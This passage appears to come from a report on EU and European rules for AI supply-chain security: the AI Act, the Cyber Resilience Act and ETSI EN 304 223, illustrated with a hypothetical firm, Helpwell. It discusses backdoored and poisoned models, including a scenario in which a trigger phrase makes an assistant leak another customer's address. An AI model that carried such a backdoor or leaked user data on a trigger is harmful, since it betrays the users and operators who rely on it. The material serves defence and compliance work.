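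Helpwell may not know how much computing power the developer used, and Annex XII would not entitle it to the figure even without the developer's exemption. If Helpwell cannot estimate the figure either, a fixed value is used instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The value is a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. For a model of this size, the lower value, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, corresponds to roughly 700 billion tokens, about 5,800 times what Helpwell used.

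A company whose modification passed the threshold would have to document only that modification, including any new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But anyone who significantly modified a model with systemic risk would take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold when it issued the guidelines. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) still advises companies to consider each case, because a "significant change" has no precise definition.

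The threshold works for its purpose of sparing thousands of small firms the duties of a model developer, but it is a poor guide to security. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a popular model can take very little computing power, so someone who did this and published the result would be far below a third of the compute used to train the original. Compressing a model involves little or no training, so the volunteers who publish compressed copies do not normally become providers either. A company may therefore download a file from someone who has no duties under Article 53, and the provider of the original model has no control over that file.

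### The amended timetable

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the 2026 amendments postponed those on high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those articles with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released before August 2025 |
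| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11, 15 and 25, for Annex III uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for safety components of Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. The office now supervises most systems that use a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. Helpwell uses another company's model, so a national authority would still supervise it.

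High-risk systems on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. If Helpwell launched its recruitment product in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to private customers without meeting Article 15. Replacing the base model might count as a significant change, which would give such firms a reason to keep an old model in service even when a newer one had better provenance.

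### The missing cybersecurity standard

The main official reason for postponement was a lack of standards. Article 15 calls for "appropriate" security without defining it. That task fell to CEN and CENELEC, the two recognised European standards bodies besides ETSI. Their draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning. Each covers prevention, detection, response, repair and control, the steps that Article 15 names. The draft also calls for tests of resistance to poisoning, with pass criteria.

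It does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so a company could follow it and still install a malicious version of LiteLLM. It also lets a provider use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies the choice in its technical file. This exception is realistic, but it leaves much to the provider's judgement.

The draft is late. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page gives August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, when national standards bodies vote and comment, but it opened on 7 May 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted public comments until 15 July. The page forecasts publication on 12 January 2027 and still lists the standard as not harmonised, so following it gives no presumption of compliance.

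The Commission has so far cited one standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its legal effect from 14 October, about three months later. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 would take effect in April, almost eight months before the duty does. If a second delay were as long as the first, the standard would take effect in late December 2027, a few weeks after the duty.

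CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive enquiry and deal with comments in the next version. If they use this measure for prEN 18282, companies may have to work with known weaknesses in the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these bodies write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

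### Whether the delay was justified

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) originally proposed linking the dates when the high-risk rules would apply to the availability of standards. The European Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, and gave three reasons for postponement: standards and other guidance were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and companies faced higher costs than expected. Without a standard, Helpwell would have had to guess in August 2026 which protections were appropriate. It might have paid for unnecessary measures or failed to take ones that an authority later demanded.

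There is also a case against the delay. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act's duties never depended on them. Companies could have started with NIST's profile or the joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies, which already explain how to verify and isolate an outside model. The delay also favours firms that had not prepared over those that had, and it gives everyone 16 more months to launch Annex III systems that will be exempt unless their design changes.

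The case for delay is convincing for Article 15, where the technical tests are still unsettled, but much weaker for the other two articles. A company can list its pretrained components, record where its data came from and sign a contract with its supplier without a European standard. Lawmakers delayed all the duties together, but they could have kept the original date for these. Companies would then have had records and agreements to use once the cybersecurity standard was ready.

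### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not explicitly require providers to sign a model, publish its hash, scan it for malware or use a file format that cannot carry code. A provider might adopt any of these measures to comply with Article 15, and an authority might expect it to, but the choice depends on the system and its risks. The EU relies mainly on the Cyber Resilience Act to address conventional software flaws. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

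The Act also does not impose a general security duty on most model developers. On the assumptions above, training Helpwell's base model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer would have to publish a training summary and respect copyright, but the Act would not require it to protect its training data or weights from tampering. Hosting sites have few obligations too, because the Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model to a public repository as its provider, not the site.

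If Helpwell learned that its recruitment product no longer complied with the Act, it would have to correct or withdraw the product and inform the shops. But if the base model's developer discovered poisoned documents in the model's training data, it would have no explicit duty to tell Helpwell. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but to the authorities rather than to companies like Helpwell. Helpwell's best protection would be a clause in its written agreement under Article 25 requiring prompt notice of any compromise, if the developer would agree to it.

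## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI components

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security conditions for selling connected hardware and software in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, and their other main duties start on 11 December 2027. One set of rules covers everything from baby monitors to operating systems, with no separate requirements for AI models. The Act's effect on the AI supply chain therefore depends on whether a model counts as a product, part of one, or neither.

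### Products, services and hosted models

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and whose foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. Components sold separately also count as products. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that no company is exempt because of its size or revenue, and that manufacturers outside the EU have the same duties. Medical devices, cars and aircraft have their own security rules.

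Whether software counts as a product under the Act depends mainly on where it runs, according to Commission guidance of 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding. An app that customers install is a product, but software that runs elsewhere and "is merely accessed by the user" is not a product on that basis alone, according to the passage quoted in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026). Websites are not products either, even though some of their code runs on the visitor's device.

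Many people use AI only through a browser, so this leaves out a large part of the market. A remote service can still come under the Act as a product's "remote data processing". cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* lists three conditions. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. A typical case is a phone app that needs a database run by its developer.

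Applied to AI, the test gives these results:

| How customers use the model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Through a browser only | Not a product |
| In an app that runs the model on the customer's device | Part of the product |
| In an app that depends on a model service the manufacturer developed | Part of the product, as remote data processing |
| In an app that sends questions to another company's model service | Usually outside the product |

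The rules in the last two rows create an odd incentive. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and builds a service around it for its app takes on duties for that service. A competitor that rents access to somebody else's model probably avoids those duties, although it can see far less of the model. Sorena, a compliance vendor, notes that such a competitor must still consider the outside service in its risk assessment and protect the app against it.

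Cloud services outside the Act may come under Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2, which requires operators of important services to manage their cybersecurity risks. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, so a small company with a browser-only AI product can be outside both laws.

### Whether model weights are software

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* interprets "computer code" as either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. The passage on this definition does not mention model weights.

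On a narrow reading, model weights are not code, because nobody writes them and a processor doesn't execute them. A separate program reads them and uses them in its calculations. The Act's recitals also mention "software and data" side by side, which suggests that lawmakers considered the two different.

The broader reading treats weights as software because of what they do. A spam filter made of a thousand hand-written rules is software, and it would be strange to treat a filter that learned the same behaviour differently. Changing the weights can change nearly everything an AI product does, even if its code stays the same. Lawmakers also meant the requirements to be technology-neutral and expected them to apply to AI, since Article 12 deals with high-risk AI systems and the matching recital mentions data poisoning. That expectation does not by itself show that weights count as software,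 because an AI system also contains ordinary code.

The narrow reading fits the wording better for a file that holds only numbers, but many releases contain more than that. The fake Llama model that JFrog found came with the attacker's code, and the attacker behind the Mir2k models used a chat template, which is a short script. A pickle file is a list of instructions, so on the narrow reading it is closer to software than a weights-only file is. A publisher that chose the safer weights-only format would therefore be less likely to have duties under the Act, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

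In the draft, the European Commission wrote that it might issue further guidance on the overlap between the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* reports that the people drafting that guidance have drawn up questions on subjects including scope and definitions. They had apparently not published any answers by early December 2026.

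Whether model weights count as software or only as data matters most to companies that supply weights alone. Once a manufacturer has built a model into a product, its duties cover the whole product and include protecting stored data and configuration from unauthorised changes, so it could not excuse a tampered model by arguing that weights are only data.

### Checking components and reporting flaws upstream

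Under Article 13(5), manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. This duty covers free components even if their developers have no duties under the Act. The Act lists four possible checks. A manufacturer can check whether the component has a CE marking (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), review its history of security updates, search public vulnerability databases, or run further security tests. One check may be enough for a low-risk component.

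These checks suit software libraries better than models. An engineer can look up LiteLLM's past releases and known flaws in a few minutes. A free model will rarely have a CE marking, its developer is more likely to release a successor than a patch, and vulnerability databases mostly catalogue flaws in code. The remaining check is further testing. The recital does not describe the tests, but manufacturers could take them from the joint guidance of March 2026. Those tests would not reliably find a backdoor, so due diligence cannot sensibly require manufacturers to guarantee that a model has none.

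A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written. This is one of the Act's more useful rules for AI, because a developer that releases a model for free may have no other way to learn about problems in products that use it. But a developer the Act doesn't cover has no duty to act on the report or warn other users.

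### The bill of materials

Part II of Annex I requires every manufacturer to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components that the product uses directly.

That minimum is too shallow for an attack like the one on LiteLLM. The list would include LiteLLM if the product used it directly. But if the product used an agent toolkit that depends on LiteLLM, the manufacturer could list only the toolkit and still comply. It would then have to look elsewhere to find out whether it had installed the malicious version. Manufacturers can choose to list deeper dependencies, and ordinary tools can usually generate that fuller list.

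The Act also leaves unclear whether an SBOM must list AI models. It defines an SBOM as a record of the components in a product's "software elements", so a manufacturer that regards model weights as data could leave out the product's most important component. The Commission could settle the question by using its power to specify the SBOM's format and contents.

Manufacturers don't have to publish the software bill of materials (SBOM) or give it to customers, but must provide it if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The authorities can also jointly study how much the EU depends on particular components. They could ask all manufacturers of a certain type of product for their SBOMs and share the results in anonymous, aggregated form. If the SBOMs named AI models, such a study could show how many products rely on the same few base models.

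### Security updates

Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. The duty lasts for a support period of at least five years, or less if people will probably use the product for a shorter time. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features, so that customers can get security fixes without accepting other changes to the product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a software manufacturer may, under certain conditions, fix only the latest version if customers can upgrade to it free of charge.

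A manufacturer that launches an AI product in December 2027 may still have to deal with flaws in its base model in 2032, when the model's developer may have stopped supporting it or closed. Security fixes are also hard to separate from feature changes when the flaw is in the weights. A programmer can correct one faulty line of code, but reliably removing a backdoor usually requires switching to a different model, which will also answer ordinary questions differently.

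A "substantial modification" is a change that makes the Act treat a product as new and requires a fresh assessment. A security update that lowers risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not count, so replacing a poisoned model should not count either. It is less clear whether replacing a sound model with a more capable one counts. That depends on whether the change affects the level of risk in a way the manufacturer had not already considered. A manufacturer that expects to change models should therefore cover those changes in its first risk assessment.

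Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duties unless their manufacturer later modifies them substantially. In its draft, the European Commission treats all copies of a downloadable software version as placed on the market on the day the manufacturer first offers that version. A version launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without an SBOM, as long as no update substantially modified it.

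### Conformity assessment, standards and fines

Before selling a product, the manufacturer has to assess it, sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. Most manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. Stricter procedures apply to "important" products, which fall into two classes, and to a few "critical" ones. Class I includes password managers, operating systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, while class II includes firewalls. A class I manufacturer generally needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied a harmonised standard or an equivalent, and a class II manufacturer always needs one. A product's class depends on its core function, so most AI products for offices and shops would be in neither.

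The standards for the Act are also late. The European standards bodies are working on about 41. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, under a revised timetable the two main standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, were due by 31 October 2026, the product-specific ones by the end of that year, and the rest by 30 October 2027. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the same site, reports that the Commission had not yet cited any of them in the Official Journal by that date. Until the Commission cites a standard there, following it gives no presumption of compliance.

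A manufacturer that breaches the security requirements or its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. The caps are €10 million or 2% for most other breaches and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The higher figure applies in each case, even to small companies. A firm with a turnover of €4 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, compared with €120,000 for breaking the AI Act's rule on supplier agreements. Authorities must take a company's size into account, so an actual fine would presumably be much lower.

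### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers do not have to report a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), severe incidents include events that could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems, such as an attacker taking over the manufacturer's update channel.

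| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

The early warning can be short, but it must name the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The second report adds an initial assessment, the measures taken so far, and any steps users can take. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

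The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer is "aware", which the Commission interprets as having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. Manufacturers may take time for that assessment but must do it as soon as possible. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that they don't have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026.

All reports go through one website run by the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each report goes first to one national response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it to the other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time, though the manufacturer can ask for a delay in exceptional circumstances.

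The CRA's reporting website opened on the day the reporting duty began, with several features missing. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the site is only in English, has no automatic filing, and does not yet accept voluntary reports. cyberresilienceact.eu found that the form for exploited vulnerabilities does not record when the manufacturer became aware, so a company has to keep its own evidence that it met the deadlines. Nobody appears to have published the number of reports from the first months, so it is impossible to tell whether any concerned an AI component.

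The reporting duty may also be hard to enforce for now, because the national authorities responsible for enforcement probably can't impose the Act's own fines for a missed report until December 2027. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) lists only two parts of the Act that started before then, the article on reporting and the chapter on the bodies that assess products, and neither includes the article on fines. Even after December 2027, micro and small enterprises will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

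### How objections changed the open-source rules

The Commission's 2022 proposal exempted free and open-source software only if it was supplied outside commercial activity, and counted charging for technical support as commercial. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, warned that it could become liable for products containing Python code even though it had earned nothing from those products. A group of organisations including the Eclipse Foundation complained that lawmakers had not involved open-source developers enough.

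The European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the version it approved that March, marks lawmakers' substantial changes to the Commission's proposal. Under the final Act, developers may accept donations if they don't intend to make a profit, and may charge for support if they only recover their costs. A non-profit is not engaged in commercial activity if it spends all its surplus on non-profit aims. The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to a project that others control.

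Lawmakers also created the category of open-source software steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and plays a main part in keeping it viable. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. These duties start in December 2027, and stewards cannot be fined.

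The changes met the main objection, since volunteers no longer risk taking on a manufacturer's duties just because a company uses their code. The changes also moved most of the work to the companies that sell the finished products. That seems fair, since those companies earn the money, but each may have to check the same library separately. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source components, which users as well as developers could pay for. One good attestation could spare many manufacturers from repeating the same checks.

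### Open-weight models and hubs

Lawmakers designed the Act's open-source rules for software with public source code, and the rules fit open-weight models badly. The European Commission's draft requires both a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the software and source code that is openly available. The Commission reasons that nobody can practically modify software without its source code. But a firm can modify a model by fine-tuning the published weights, without seeing the training code or data. One could therefore argue that the weights are the model's source code. Another reading is that the source is the training code and data, in which case most open-weight models are not open source under the Act.

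The dispute hardly matters for a university that publishes a model and earns nothing from it, since the university is not engaged in commercial activity. A company that charges for its weights would be a manufacturer if weights are software. The classification is harder for a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service. If the model counts as open source, the company can argue that it doesn't monetise the model itself. Otherwise, only the general test of commercial activity applies, and intending to monetise other services through a free product can count as commercial activity under that test.

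Under the Act, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it, so a hub like Hugging Face is not responsible for every model its users upload. It could become a distributor if it supplied models commercially itself, or a steward of free software that it helps to maintain. The hosting rule protects a useful public service, but it also means the Act did not oblige Hugging Face to look for the Mir2k models.

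### How compliance carries over to the AI Act

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but only for products that are within the Act's scope and are also high-risk AI systems. Such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The last two conditions appear in an extract published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

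The third condition prevents manufacturers from treating the rule as automatic. A company could secure its app, servers and libraries well but never consider data poisoning. Under the recital on Article 12, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should include data poisoning and other AI-specific attacks in their risk assessment. A declaration would be weak if the assessment behind it omitted these attacks. Taylor Wessing (2025) also points out that the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements apply separately.

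The manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment for the cybersecurity requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment, this is a self-assessment. However, if the AI Act would allow self-assessment for an important or critical product that needs a stricter assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, the stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity part. Without this exception, a manufacturer could avoid an outside assessor by adding a high-risk AI function to such a product.

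The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. A provider that launches such a system in those nine days will have to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act without relying on Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Helpwell as a manufacturer

Helpwell runs its assistant on rented computers. If the shops and their customers only use the assistant through web pages, it is probably not a product, so Helpwell is not a manufacturer. Suppose Helpwell also sells the shops an app in which their staff can read conversations and edit the assistant's draft replies. The app is a product, and it cannot produce drafts without the service Helpwell developed around its fine-tuned model. That service is therefore remote data processing, and Helpwell is the manufacturer of the app and the service together. Helpwell can't pass this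 role to the developer of the base model, because it sells the product under its own name.

If Helpwell launches the app after 11 December 2027, it must exercise due diligence on the base model. It should record the exact version and hash, confirm who published the model, and read the configuration file and chat template as carefully as it would read code. It should then load the weights in a format that cannot contain code, first on an isolated machine, and test how the assistant behaves. The Act does not require Helpwell to inspect training data that the developer keeps private. Helpwell would be wise to list the model in its SBOM even if weights turn out not to be software, because the model is the component most likely to surprise an authority.

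Suppose the app is already on sale and someone exploits a backdoor in the model by typing a trigger phrase that makes the assistant put another customer's address in a draft reply. At 10:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, after checking its logs, Helpwell is reasonably certain that this was an attack. Under the Act, a vulnerability is a flaw in the product, so Helpwell has to report the backdoor whether or not the weights count as software.

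The early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday. If Helpwell starts blocking the trigger phrase on Tuesday, that already counts as a mitigation, so the final report is due 14 days later, on 16 February, even if Helpwell needs until March to replace the model. Helpwell must also tell the affected shops. The leak could also count as a severe incident, which would require a final report by 4 March if Helpwell filed the notification on 4 February.

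Recognising the attack would be harder than meeting the deadlines. Language models make mistakes without any attacker, so Helpwell might dismiss the wrong address as an ordinary error. The 24-hour deadline would then start only when somebody noticed a pattern. If Helpwell's own tests revealed the backdoor before anyone had used it, the firm would not have to report it to the authorities. Because the app went on sale before 11 December 2027, the Act would also not require Helpwell to remove the backdoor or tell the base model's developer, unless it substantially modified the app after that date.

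Other companies that use the same model might hear nothing. The national response teams receive a report about Helpwell's app, not the model, and would have to work out which other products contain the model. Helpwell could help by including the model's name and hash in the general product information on the 72-hour form.

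## The British code, the ETSI standard and rules in Asia

Neither EU law clearly requires the developer of Helpwell's base model to publish a hash or to warn customers about poisoned training data. A British code from January 2025 calls for both. The code is voluntary, but ETSI has since turned it into a European standard that buyers can write into contracts. In Asia, Singapore has voluntary guidelines, while China has binding rules on generative AI.

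### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's technology ministry consulted on a plan for an AI security code between May and August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government published the Code on 31 January 2025, with 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government argued that AI needs its own code because of risks such as data poisoning, and told companies to treat it as an addition to the general code for software.

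The government always meant to take the Code to ETSI. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025, less than three months after the Code came out. The specification has the same 13 principles as the Code, divided into 72 provisions. Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, says it is based on the British consultation.

A full European standard also needs approval from national standards bodies, which had from 8 September to 8 December 2025 to comment and vote. ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on the last day, published it the same month and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). The foreword, reproduced in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), sets 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Estonia and Slovenia adopted it within weeks.

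The provisions on the supply chain hardly changed between versions. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) listed 21 outside documents, including frameworks by Google, Cisco and Amazon, as normative references, which means that a reader needs them to apply the standard. The December version usefully makes them optional reading, so a company can claim conformity without following a competitor's framework. Both versions contain a small error: they refer readers to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and does not mention open source.

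### Who should follow it

The Code and the standard assign each provision to a role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy one in their infrastructure, and data custodians control the data. Helpwell is a developer because it fine-tunes its base model, and a system operator because it runs the finished assistant. The shops' staff and customers are end-users.

The UK government says organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the Code's scope. A hub that only hosts other people's models seems to fit that description, so it would have no responsibility under the Code to look for files like the Mir2k models. The Code is also not meant for academics whose systems will never be deployed. That is reasonable for a laboratory experiment, but a researcher who posts a model online can't know whether a company will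 later build it into a product.

### The supply chain provisions

Both documents use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. These words apply only to organisations that choose to follow the document. According to the National Law Review, a business that chooses to comply with the Code must meet every required provision.

Principle 7 covers the supply chain and principle 8 covers documentation. This table lists the provisions in both, with their numbers in the Code and in ETSI (2025).

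| Code | EN 304 223 | Who | Force | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 5.2.3-1 | Developers, operators | Shall | Follow secure software supply chain processes |
| 7.2 | 5.2.3-2 | Operators | Shall | Be able to justify, in writing, using a model or component that is not well documented or secured |
| 7.2.1 | 5.2.3-2.1 | Developers, operators | Shall | Assess the risk of that component and put protections in place |
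| 7.2.2 | 5.2.3-2.2 | Operators | Shall | Share this documentation with end-users in an accessible way |
| 7.3 | 5.2.3-3 | Developers, operators | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 7.4 | 5.2.3-4 | Operators | Shall | Tell end-users before updating a model |
| 8.1 | 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Shall | Keep an audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans |
| 8.1 | 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Should | Give that documentation to operators and data custodians |
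| 8.1.1 | 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Should | Include training data sources, limitations and likely failures |
| 8.1.2 | 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Shall | Release hashes for model components they make available to others |
| 8.2 | 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Shall | Document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it |
| 8.2.1 | 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Should | Record at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time |
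| 8.3 | 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Should | Log changes to system prompts and other configuration |

Other requirements in the standard also affect suppliers. A firm must assess the AI-specific risks of any external component, keep an inventory of its assets and how they depend on one another, and give the system only the permissions it needs.

### Justifying an undocumented model

ETSI does not define "well-documented", but a model with secret training data would be hard to describe that way. Helpwell would therefore need a written reason for using its base model. The standard's example of a reason is that a component has only one supplier. Helpwell can't give that reason, since there are thousands of language models, but it could explain that every model it could afford had secret training data too. It would then assess the risk, list its protections (such as letting the assistant look up only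 the current customer's order), and share the document with the shops.

The standard does not define which reasons are good enough, so a determined firm could justify almost anything. The duty still has some value because Helpwell has to notice that the training data is unknown and write it down, and a shop that reads the document can ask questions or choose another supplier. The provision on sharing is harder to follow sensibly. End-users include the shops' own customers, few of whom want to read a risk assessment, and a detailed list of weaknesses would also interest attackers. The best reading of "accessible" is probably a short public notice, with a fuller version for the shops.

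To re-run evaluations, Helpwell has to test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's published scores. These tests could reveal that the file Helpwell downloaded behaves differently from the one the developer tested, but they would rarely reveal a backdoor.

ETSI's duty to announce updates has no set notice period. If Helpwell found that its model was poisoned and wanted to replace it at once, a message sent minutes before the change would satisfy the provision.

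### Hashes, data records and warnings

The rule on hashes is stricter than the American guidance in NIST's profile, which only recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures. The rule covers "model components", which could include the configuration file and chat template as well as the weights. ETSI writes that hashes let others verify a component's authenticity, but this is true only if they get the hash from a source they already trust. None of the provisions requires or recommends a digital signature, which would address this problem.

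ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned training data only after training, "if at all". The records are meant to help at that point. Suppose researchers report that someone altered a set of Wikipedia pages for six hours one day. A developer that had recorded each page's address and collection time could check within minutes whether it had copied the altered versions. The public summary under the EU AI Act is not detailed enough for this check. A web crawler can save the extra record automatically, and even for several billion pages it takes up little space next to the text itself. It is therefore odd that ETSI only recommends recording the most useful detail, using "should" rather than making it a requirement.

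The developer also doesn't have to show anyone these records. Helpwell could ask the developer to search them, but sharing documentation with operators is a recommendation too.

A provision under principle 3 partly makes up for this. When developers identify a security threat that they cannot resolve, they must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. If a developer can resolve the threat with an update, another provision requires it to notify operators of the update. Either way, Helpwell should hear about a poisoned base model if the model's developer follows the standard and knows who the operators are. The developer of a free model usually has no list of the people who downloaded it, so in practice the developer would have to post a public notice.

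The provisions do not mention file formats that can carry code, and bills of materials appear only in the list of references. A company could reasonably count both as part of "secure software supply chain processes", but an auditor could not fail a company for ignoring them based on the wording alone. ETSI has published a separate guide, TR 104 128, with examples of how to carry out the provisions.

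### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A contract can make the standard binding. Suppose a Dutch retail chain agrees to buy Helpwell's assistant on condition that Helpwell conforms to EN 304 223. The contract then requires Helpwell to meet every provision that uses "shall". If Helpwell ships a model component without a hash, it has broken the contract, and the chain can use whatever remedies the contract provides.

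The clause should name the version of the standard, V2.1.1, since ETSI may revise the text. It should also list any recommendation that the buyer wants to make compulsory, such as recording the date of collection, because citing the standard alone leaves its recommendations optional. And it should specify what evidence Helpwell has to provide. ETSI has a companion document for this, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms.

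Under the standard, a firm that works with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. It should also check that its contracts with cloud companies support compliance. Helpwell would therefore put similar clauses in its agreements with the contractor that cleans its data and, if it had enough bargaining power, with the company that rents it computers. A large buyer's requirement could thus reach firms that the buyer has never heard of.

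Helpwell can't make the developer of the free base model document its data, a gap that NIST's profile also leaves. The British code at least addresses this case, because under it Helpwell has to tell its own customers that the documentation is missing.

### No presumption of compliance with EU law

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. The title "European standard" could mislead a buyer into thinking otherwise.

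The cover of EN 304 223 has the label "European Standard", while the cover of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for routers, modems intended for the connection to the internet* (2026), a draft for the Cyber Resilience Act, has "Harmonised European Standard". Estonia's national catalogue lists "None" under related directives and regulations in its entry for EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). Adoption by national bodies makes the text an Estonian or Slovenian standard but doesn't link it to any law.

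The standard can still help a company with both laws. Helpwell's inventory, risk assessment and test results would be useful evidence of the due diligence over components that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, though an authority could ask for more. ETSI notes that those the standard calls "developers" can be "providers" under the AI Act, and that operators can be deployers or, if they change the system, providers. This helps a company work out which legal duties to look up, but following the standard does not by itself fulfil them.

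### Singapore and its neighbours

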